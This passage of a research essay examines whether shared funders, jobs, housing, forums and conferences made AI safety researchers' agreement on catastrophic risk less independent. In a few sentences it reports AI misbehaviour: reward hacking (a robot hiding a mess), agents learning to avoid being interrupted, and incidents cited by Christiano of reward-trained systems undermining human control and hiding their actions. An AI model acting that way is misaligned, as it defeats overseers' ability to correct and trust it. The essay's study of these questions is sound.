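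### Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic's first investors

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, supported both MIRI and the companies. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and paid for its entire Puerto Rico conference. MIRI lists $1.6 million from him and $3.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he has financed since 2019. He was an early investor in DeepMind, before Google bought it.

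In May 2021 Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others. The center, a Swiss nonprofit, also gave grants and now does so under the name Macroscopic. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, and Anthropic again listed Tallinn and the center among the investors.

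The first budget for Anthropic's safety researchers therefore came partly from the same two men whose money supported MIRI. Unlike a donor to MIRI, an investor in Anthropic owns part of the company and gains if it prospers, and so has a financial reason to want it to continue, whatever the investor thinks about the risk.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of donors by a grantmaking platform, reports that since October 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures have by default kept no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in companies that the AI policies they fund would affect. The rule came more than five years after Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

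MIRI and Anthropic both took money from Tallinn but reached nearly opposite conclusions about what to do. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, while Anthropic competes to build the most capable systems. Tallinn himself now favours restrictions such as speed limits and off-switches for AI. The two groups could disagree about policy while agreeing that AI could be catastrophic, so a donor worried about catastrophe had reason to support both.

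### Whether a common funder narrowed the field

The records of these decisions partly support the suspicion that Open Philanthropy favoured people who agreed with it. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" and said something similar about MIRI. It had chosen Russell partly because he already shared its worries. When it reconsidered MIRI, it gave weight to the new reviewer's opinion partly because the reviewer was interested in AI safety, a quality that an equally able reviewer who thought the whole subject mistaken would have lacked.

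Open Philanthropy did not limit its funding to the methods its advisers preferred. MIRI, whose programme Open Philanthropy doubted, received $14.6 million between 2016 and 2020, almost a quarter of what MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI together received in the grants listed up to 2021. Open Philanthropy also disagreed with OpenAI's original plan to distribute powerful AI widely, which it thought might be dangerous. It counted this difference in starting assumptions as a reason for working together.

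The two findings are compatible because they concern different beliefs. Open Philanthropy funded groups with a range of opinions about how to make AI safe, but all the recipients in the table already took the danger seriously. Its money could make the groups' errors about method less alike, since mathematicians and machine learning engineers are likely to make different mistakes. It did little to correct any error about the danger itself, because all these recipients would have shared it.

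MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, fifteen years before its first Open Philanthropy grant. Christiano and Russell were also worried about the problem before the large grants arrived, so the grants cannot be why the founders agreed about it.

Common funding probably influenced later researchers more than it influenced the founders. The 2016 grant paid for a centre where Berkeley students could work on alignment, and the grants to MIRI paid for additional researchers. Students who shared the founders' worries could now find a supervisor and a salary, but those who thought the worries exaggerated had no similar reason to enter the field. Common funding is therefore only a small reason to discount the founders' agreement, but a larger reason to discount agreement among the researchers who joined after 2016.

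The best evidence on whether donors narrowed the field would be the proposals they turned down. If a donor had repeatedly rejected good work by sceptics, that would show narrowing directly. If few sceptics had applied, the cause would have come before the grant decisions. Open Philanthropy could not publish the proposals it rejected in 2015, so outsiders can compare the winning proposals only with one another.

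### How concentrated the funding is now

Coefficient Giving still provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on course to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is two and a half times the total of the grants in the earlier table.

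Decisions are also much faster. The 2016 review of MIRI took a dozen reviewers and about 100 hours of one officer's time, and led to a $500,000 grant. In 2026 Coefficient took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Faster decisions suit a funder that thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but they leave less time to find an outside critic.

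Manifund estimated what each of the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million (72%) | $1 billion (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million (13%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $200 million (11%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (6%) | $64 million (3%) |
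| Macroscopic | $30 million (5%) | $100 million (5%) |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million (5%) |
| Others listed | $32 million (6%) | $138 million (7%) |

The estimates are rough. They include some money twice, because funders give to one another, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Economists often convert shares like these into an equivalent number of equal-sized firms by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. On that measure, AI safety had the equivalent of about 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and has about 3 in 2026.

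Even this probably overstates how separate the funders are. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of the grants and Moskovitz $29 million. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new system for distributing grants. Moskovitz gave MIRI another $10 million directly, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

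Some people who once applied for grants now help award them. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the fifteen evaluators who recommend grants for Lightcone Commons, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to be the second-largest funder this year. Yudkowsky and Christiano are not interchangeable, and their presence may well protect unpopular research. But both have long thought that AI could be catastrophic, so including them does not bring in a different view of the danger.

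Some new money comes from less closely connected funders. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz, across all the causes it supports. Governments have also started paying for alignment research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up the Alignment Project in 2025, although Anthropic is among the project's backers. The project has £27 million and has announced its first 60 awards.

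*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Coefficient's own figures make that hard to believe. The individual grants in the dataset from 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million from all sources, including governments, which is less than Coefficient alone committed in 2025.

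## People who worked in more than one group

The groups also shared people. Researchers changed employers, wrote papers with colleagues at other groups and, in a few cases, lived with them. These contacts could have spread a belief from one group to another or forced people to defend it. Christiano had more of these contacts than almost anyone else in the field, and he left an unusually full record of his disagreements with the people around him.

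### Christiano's career

Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he took an idea about mathematical logic to a week-long MIRI workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) credits the resulting paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", to Christiano, Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google.

The paper found a way around a famous theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski showed that a formal language rich enough to discuss its own sentences can't also define which of them are true. If it could, it would contain a version of "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. The four authors replaced truth with probability. They proved that a system can assign a probability P to each of its sentences, including sentences about P itself, so that for any sentence φ and any fractions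 a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system can represent its own probabilities accurately to any finite precision. The troublesome sentence becomes "this sentence has probability less than 1", and the system gives it probability 1. It also gives probability 1 to the true claims that this value is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, and to the false claim that it is below 1. That tiny error is enough to avoid the contradiction. The proof shows that such probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them.

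MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits Christiano with the original idea and the institute's workshops with developing it. So he contributed to MIRI's agent foundations work as a visitor before he became the best-known advocate of a rival approach.

In 2019 Paul Christiano still disagreed with MIRI's researchers about a great deal. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal 2019) lists seven of these disagreements. AI Impacts, a forecasting project once based at MIRI, was looking for people who were relatively hopeful about AI, and Bergal interviewed him for it. One disagreement was about an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but the humans it produced use contraception, which suggests that training a mind towards a goal need not give it that goal. Christiano answered that if people tried,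 they could probably breed animals that were slightly smarter than humans and also friendly and docile.

He also thought the field's failure to solve many safety problems was weak evidence that they were hard. He expected many of the theoretical ones to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. He was more hopeful than MIRI about checking what happens inside an AI system. He wanted aligned AI that could compete with unaligned AI, whereas MIRI aimed for a narrow system that could do its job without destroying the world.

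Christiano had clearly tested MIRI's arguments, because he rejected several of them. But all seven disagreements concern how hard the problem is or what would count as solving it. He and MIRI agreed that badly aligned AI could be a catastrophe.

By then, according to Bergal, Christiano was a member of OpenAI's safety team, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a board member of Ought, a research nonprofit. Filan adds that he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and had co-founded the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a mathematics camp for high school students. Christiano may therefore have influenced what OpenAI, the Oxford institute and Open Philanthropy each told outsiders about whether AI was dangerous.

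In 2023 Christiano became one of the first five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove a growing share of its directors, rising to a majority within four years. A large enough majority of stockholders can change these rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and all five were connected to Open Philanthropy or to GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of. Zach Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy and Neil Buddy Shah at GiveWell. Open Philanthropy had funded Kanika Bahl's charity and a research centre that Jason Matheny founded, and Christiano was an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

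He left the trust in April 2024 for a government job, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The U.S. Department of Commerce names him as the institute's Head of AI Safety in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His work there included evaluating the most capable models for national security risks. He still advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since September 2026 he has also sat on the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

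Commenters on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued about whether anyone could serve on the board and stay independent. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with low integrity. Others asked about the agreement OpenAI had required departing staff to sign, which barred them from criticising the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and had never said so publicly. He also said that he held no OpenAI shares then and had held none when he joined the government.

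An agreement like that discourages former staff from criticizing a company, so they look more content than they are. It would not obviously discourage them from expressing doubts about whether AI is dangerous. In any case, Christiano has been fairly blunt since he joined the OpenAI board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later, he told Patel that the companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could stop others from stealing their models and research.

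### Other moves between the groups

Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015 and then went to work for GiveWell, whose staff at the time also handled Open Philanthropy's grants. He is the most direct example of someone moving from a research group to its funder. A year later, Open Philanthropy's reviewers were still largely unimpressed by MIRI's research, which suggests that the funder did not simply adopt MIRI's opinions when he arrived.

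Andrew Critch worked at MIRI and then at CHAI, and founded BERI, a nonprofit that supplied CHAI with machine learning engineers. Rohin Shah was a member of CHAI during his doctorate at Berkeley, then joined DeepMind's safety team. Evan Hubinger went from MIRI to Anthropic. In his 2025 essay on why alignment remains hard, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, he thanked Jan Leike and Chris Olah, among others, for discussing it with him. Leike had previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Olah had advised Open Philanthropy.

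Leike left OpenAI in protest in 2024 and soon afterwards complained publicly that safety had lost out to new products. He joined a company founded by former OpenAI staff, so he remained among people who thought AI might be catastrophic.

Shane Legg's connection is the oldest, so it matters more for tracing where the beliefs began. Before he co-founded DeepMind, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, awarded him a prize for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He knew of the institute's concerns early on, but the prize doesn't show that his own came from the institute. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, developed a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence. Hutter later supervised Leike's doctorate too, so part of DeepMind's safety research has an academic origin outside the four groups.

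The senior professors at CHAI had fewer of these ties. Joseph Halpern and Bart Selman of Cornell, Michael Wellman of Michigan and Tom Griffiths of Berkeley were well known in established fields before the centre existed. None of them came to the subject through a job at MIRI or on a company's safety team. If they had independently concluded that AI could be catastrophic, their opinions would deserve more weight from an outsider than those of a few more people from Christiano's circle. But a professor can join a centre because its research problems are interesting, so membership alone is weak evidence of how large that professor thinks the danger is.

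The groups also became less separate over time. Pieter Abbeel, another founding professor at the centre, worked at OpenAI for a while, and Anca Dragan later led AI safety at Google DeepMind.

### Papers across group lines

Joint papers are a better guide than job titles to who worked together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors. Dario Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano was at Berkeley and John Schulman was at OpenAI. They described five ways a machine learning system might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (a negative side effect), or cover a mess so it can't see it (reward hacking). It might also behave well only when people have time to check its work, try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one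 it trained in.

Four of those six authors were the Open Philanthropy technical advisers who judged MIRI's research in 2016. They had just written a rival agenda together, which started from current machine learning methods, so it isn't surprising that they agreed agent foundations was a poor bet if deep learning led to powerful AI soon. They may well have been right, but their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among four reviewers who had not recently settled on a research plan together.

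In the same year, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also affiliated with MIRI, wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents". They considered a robot that gets rewards for carrying boxes in from outside. Whenever it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it indoors. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward and stop doing it, even though its designers didn't want the interruptions to change its behavior.

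Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning methods would avoid this. A common method called Q-learning already does, because it judges each step by the best action that could follow, regardless of what the robot does next. A related method, Sarsa, judges each step by the action that does follow, so forced stops distort its estimates, but they showed that a small change fixes this. The result is mathematical, so readers can check it without trusting MIRI or DeepMind.

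*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) brought together researchers from the two leading AI laboratories. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, while Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg were at DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. The paper made reinforcement learning from human feedback practical for deep learning. In its experiments, people compared short clips of a simulated robot or a video game. By its estimate, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or around $36 at the US minimum wage. It cited work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning from Russell's group.

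In 2018 Leike, Legg and Amodei, with three other researchers, published a sequel that combined preferences with human demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Leike and Legg wrote with David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Martic and Vishal Maini, proposed a wider research programme based on the same idea. Christiano and Amodei helped write a 2020 OpenAI paper that applied human feedback to summarising text. Other researchers took up the method, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), and it became a standard part of training chatbots.

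The spread of this technique is weak evidence of groupthink, because people outside the collaboration could run it and see whether it worked. In 2017 there was no such test for the claim that very capable AI could escape human control, so agreement about it could spread through the same friendships with less chance of being corrected if the claim was wrong.

These papers and careers connect five of the six possible pairs of groups:

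| Groups | Connection |
|---|---|
| MIRI and Christiano | "Definability of Truth", 2013 |
| MIRI and CHAI | Critch worked at both |
| MIRI and the company teams | "Safely Interruptible Agents", 2016; Hubinger's move to Anthropic |
| Christiano and the company teams | Christiano's years at OpenAI; the 2017 paper on human preferences |
| CHAI and the company teams | Shah's move to DeepMind |
| Christiano and CHAI | Both at Berkeley, but Christiano studied in the theory group |

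Most of these connections came too late to explain why the founders were worried. Russell was concerned before CHAI existed, so Critch's arrival there can't have caused his concern. The most likely exceptions are Christiano's early work with MIRI and Legg's contact with the Singularity Institute.

### Shared houses and a board seat

Some of the ties were personal. When Open Philanthropy added money to the 2015 grant round, it published a list of its staff's connections to the applicants. Soares, who had just taken over MIRI, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman. Their colleague Nick Beckstead, who took part in decisions about the grant, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was still a research associate there. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the round,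 was Beckstead's friend and former co-worker. Open Philanthropy also mentioned an unnamed applicant who was both a friend of several staff and one of its paid scientific advisers.

When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Christiano, its two advisers who worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and they later married. Daniela and Dario went on to co-found Anthropic.

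The grant put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, serious study of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

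Open Philanthropy's staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. They wanted to be close to such a company before transformative AI arrived. They expected the informal relationships between the two staffs to help, and listed them among the reasons for the partnership.

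That reasoning makes sense for a donor who wants influence, but closeness also makes a grantee harder to judge. One of Open Philanthropy's tests of the partnership was whether it had changed OpenAI's behaviour or Open Philanthropy's thinking. Either change would have counted as a success, but a change in the funder's thinking could also have been a sign that it was becoming less independent of OpenAI, and the people best placed to tell which had happened were housemates.

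Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and in September of that year OpenAI (2021) announced that Toner was joining it. She was by then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the research centre that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. In November 2023 she and other directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and she left the board.

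In August 2017, five months after announcing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing staff relationships by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It said that some of them had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees, and that it would continue to consider such ties internally. The privacy concern is reasonable, but the change makes later ties harder to trace. Personal ties seem to cluster between 2015 and 2017 partly because Open Philanthropy listed them in those years.

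### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration on a much larger scale in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The study compares researchers in AI safety with those in AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with present harms such as biased decisions.

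The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It kept a paper if it contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and a language model classified it as relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% contained only ethics keywords, and the rest contained both.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, with a link between any two who had written together. The main results were:

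| Measure | Observed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Links between authors in the same field | 83.1% | About 50% if authors paired up at random |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% with shuffled labels |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% with shuffled labels |

The first and clearest result is that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher led to another safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher led to another ethics researcher. But these percentages are consistent with each other only if every counted link joins two people who were each classed as either safety or ethics. About half of the authors in the network had work that matched both lists, so the calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one field. Either choice probably makes the fields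 look further apart than they are.

The third result is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the paths between the two fields run through a few prolific authors, but nearly as many would if the field labels were arbitrary, because a few people with very many co-authors connect almost any network of this kind.

The study can't show how separate the four alignment groups were. It would label both a MIRI logician and an OpenAI engineer as safety researchers. It starts in 2020, near the end of the period in question, and omits blog posts and preprints, where MIRI and Christiano published much of their work. People who write a paper together can also hold different beliefs, as Christiano's work with Yudkowsky shows.

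Safety researchers have mostly written papers with one another rather than with AI ethics researchers, who are among the informed critics most likely to reject the safety field's starting point. Many ethics researchers argue that concern about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

### Whether moving tested the belief

When Critch went from MIRI to CHAI, and Hubinger from MIRI to Anthropic, each met people with different ideas about how to make AI safe, but would have met few who thought the whole problem imaginary. Such moves therefore tested people's views on methods more than their belief in the danger. A list of moves between alignment groups also leaves out anyone who stopped believing in the danger and went to work on something else.

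Moves between groups could still make their errors more alike. A researcher who has absorbed a mistaken assumption takes it to the next employer, where it may look like an independent opinion. Muehlhauser's case suggests that opinions, at least about research, are far from certain to spread this way. But Open Philanthropy already took AI risk seriously when he arrived, so his move is weak evidence of how it would have treated an opinion it didn't share.

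Christiano's change of mind is better evidence that someone inside this network could respond to events. In 2019 he told Bergal that several things might alter his relatively hopeful view, including whether future AI systems became deceptive. By September 2026 he was much more worried. He said this was mainly because AI might soon automate AI research, and because recent incidents suggested that systems trained to earn reward might really undermine human control and hide what they had done. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He had named deception as something that might change his view seven years before he cited evidence of it, which is hard to explain if he had merely taken his opinion from the people he lived and worked with.

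## Forums and conferences where the groups met

Few researchers worked in more than one group or wrote papers with a rival. Many more read the same websites and went to the same meetings, where a belief could spread quickly to most of the field and where the groups did much of their arguing.

### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

Yudkowsky began writing regularly for a wide audience in 2006, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 his essays became the core of a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted on posts and comments. Many of the early essays were about how to reason well, but they also introduced a good number of readers to AI risk. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the site's users have described that risk, counts LessWrong as a main centre of the debate for over a decade.

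In December 2010, while still an undergraduate, Christiano posted "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI" on LessWrong. He proposed running a possibly dangerous AI entirely on encrypted data, so that it could affect the outside world only through answers its keepers chose to decrypt. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's phrase, so Christiano was using MIRI's vocabulary about two years before he helped write "Definability of Truth". His approach already differed from that of Yudkowsky, who had long warned against relying on containment.

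By the mid-2010s the discussion had scattered across several sites. In 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for technical work on its own research programme. Christiano wrote mainly on his own blog, and OpenAI and DeepMind's safety researchers had blogs too. None of these sites suited a conversation among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field, and authors couldn't tell what their readers already knew.

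The team that had rebuilt LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018 to bring the discussion back together. Oliver Habryka, the lead developer, explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* on MIRI's blog that the site would replace MIRI's forum and take over its posts. He and three colleagues thanked several supporters who already had ties to the groups, including BERI, the nonprofit that hired engineers for CHAI, and Nick Beckstead, who had taken part in Open Philanthropy's decisions about the 2015 grants.

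### Who could post

Between 50 and 100 members could post on the Alignment Forum directly. The developers planned to recruit one moderator each from CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI who could invite others, because people inside those organisations knew their colleagues' work best. Every post and comment also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply.

Members could promote a non-member's LessWrong post or comment by copying it to the forum if they thought it was good enough. Its author could then earn forum reputation points and use them to vote. The two sites kept separate scores, so popularity with LessWrong's general readers did not count as standing among researchers. If members often promoted and voted for an author's work, the moderators would notice the author as a possible new member.

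In August 2021 the team also let non-members submit posts for review. Full membership still required several existing members to be excited about a candidate's work, and working on alignment professionally was not enough. By then several hundred people had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so most contributors were not full members.

This kind of vetting keeps out bad work, but it can also favour people who already agree with the members. The developers described their first priority as preventing a catastrophe from unaligned AI. Someone who thought that danger was imaginary would have had to impress people who had made careers of working on it. Sceptics could still post on LessWrong, and members could promote a good criticism to the Alignment Forum, but that left the decision to the people being criticised.

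Before the launch, the team surveyed the people it had invited to test the site, and 34 replied. Assuming the site had one new post a day, they rated how often they would like to see each kind of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts).

| Kind of post | Average rating |
|---|---|
| New theory of the sort done at MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research of the sort done at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
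| Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with an uncertain link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of very basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Forecasting with no special relevance to alignment | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

Theory and machine learning received almost the same average score, which suggests that the early users wanted to read work from rival groups. Both averages, from 34 answers, were above 4 on a five-point scale, so few users can have had no interest in the other side's work, even if there were two camps that each favoured their own. They were less keen on going back to basic questions about advanced AI, which is normal among specialists, who don't want to keep reopening the foundations of their subject. This also meant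 that the forum gave its users more practice at criticising proposed solutions than at questioning whether they needed a solution.

### What newcomers read first

The forum opened with three series of introductory essays, which the team published at about one post a day for six to eight weeks. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, on the difficulty of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* described how a person might use AI assistants to supervise a more capable AI. Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, compiled *Value Learning*. By 2021 the recommended list also included *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind, so the list covered all four lineages.

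A newcomer could therefore learn each method from someone who believed in it, and could see from the first week that the experts disagreed. This is better than learning about MIRI from its critics or about Christiano from MIRI. But the three original series were about how to make AI safe or why that was hard. Only Ngo's was mainly an argument that advanced AI might be dangerous. Nobody on the list argued that it wasn't, so a diligent reader who had learned enough to choose between MIRI and Christiano would still have been poorly prepared to doubt both.

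The list strongly influenced some readers. One person who found it in late 2021 followed it literally and started with *Embedded Agency* because it came first. That reader found the series a confusing introduction and did not realise at the time that anything beyond the four recommended works was important to read.

### Summits, workshops and conferences

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, ran the earliest of the large meetings. This was the Singularity Summit, a conference held from 2006 to 2012 about the prospect of machines smarter than people. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco, shortly before they founded DeepMind with Suleyman. They met Peter Thiel, who was funding the institute, through the summit, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors.

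Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety and is now one of the field's harshest critics. Torres argued that Hassabis and Legg had a fairly long history in the movement around superintelligence and founded DeepMind because of its ideas. The summit and Legg's earlier prize from the institute are evidence of that history. They are weaker evidence that the movement's ideas led to DeepMind, because people who already expect superintelligence are the most likely to speak at a conference about it.

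MIRI's research workshops were much smaller. A few mathematicians and programmers would spend about a week on the institute's open problems, and Christiano's work on probability and truth grew out of one of these workshops. They also helped MIRI recruit. Soares, then an engineer at Google, attended one in 2013, joined the staff the next year and was running the institute by 2015.

The Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 brought together people from every lineage. Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people attended three days of talks and discussions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Muehlhauser came from MIRI, and Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman from DeepMind. Other attendees included Christiano; Russell and Selman, who helped start CHAI the following year; Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI; and Hanson, who had publicly disputed Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly AI would advance.

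The Future of Life Institute listed three main results: an open letter, a document on research priorities, and Musk's pledge for the 2015 grants. More than 8,600 people signed the letter, including many AI researchers with no connection to the four groups. But the letter only called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which people could support because they worried about unreliable software or lost jobs, so the signatures are weak evidence that researchers outside the groups expected a catastrophe.

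In May and June 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, three weeks of talks and workshops in Berkeley. Russell, Selman, Wellman and Russell's student Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke there, a few months before CHAI opened. Other speakers included Christiano, Critch of MIRI, and Jan Leike, who joined DeepMind soon afterwards. The workshops covered how to see what an AI system is doing, how to make it tolerate errors, how to specify what people want from it, and how to model agents that interact. MIRI hosted some speakers who thought its approach was mistaken, which suggests it was open to criticism.

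The Future of Life Institute held a larger conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, in California. Hassabis, Russell, Bostrom, Musk, Selman and Tallinn sat on the same panel about superintelligence, and the attendees produced a list of 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees who considered it agreed. A rule like this removes most points of disagreement, so the list understates how divided the attendees were. For example, even someone who thought the expected impact of catastrophic risks from AI was tiny could accept the principle that people should plan for those risks in proportion to their expected impact.

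CHAI has run its own workshops since 2017, usually once a year. There, Russell's students could present value learning to researchers from the companies and the other groups, and hear objections from people who used different methods.

MIRI organised the early summits and its own first workshops, the only meetings held early enough to have shaped the founders' views. The later conferences probably helped mainly by making concern about AI respectable among other researchers.

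### Ahmed's study of the community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study this community from the outside. A seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, names the colleagues as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. The five published "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge.

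*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes its project as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of how a group behaves. The study began by looking at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's short-lived charity. It then examined four areas in which the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

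Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists, people worried about human extinction and AI safety researchers had merged into a single community. Its recruitment and research supported each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find a job through an effective altruist careers site, and then post research on a forum that the next student would read. Members had also spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, so officials who consulted several of these organisations might be hearing from one community.

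In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed added that people posted research on the forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly. Many had studied the same few subjects, mainly computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and had read the same few books. But Ahmed found most interviewees sincere, and not all of them called themselves effective altruists. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used a Future Fund grant to take a term off teaching without looking into the donor's aims, so people with the same donor did not always share the same beliefs.

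The study started with one donor's list of grants, which probably affected what it found, since this method will find people connected by money in almost any field. It also began in 2022, when the founders had already held their views for many years. It did not compare AI safety with another specialised field, such as string theory, whose members also share textbooks, conferences and jargon. It can't distinguish people who accepted an argument because it was good from people who accepted it because their friends did, since both groups would read the same forums and apply for the same jobs.

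The special issue's peer review was also unusual. Its editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, several of which had struggled to find a publisher. The editors also considered reviews from earlier submissions. They thought computing conferences resisted criticism of the computing community, and they may well be right. But the contributors shared a critical view of the AI industry, so they were less likely than a mixed panel to notice weaknesses in that view. Alignment researchers have the same problem when they review one another's work on a forum.

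Later critics have built on the study. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites it to show that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes rules for publishing methods and data so that outsiders can check claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terms and sources. These criticisms are useful, but they rely partly on the same research, so they aren't independent findings of the same fault.

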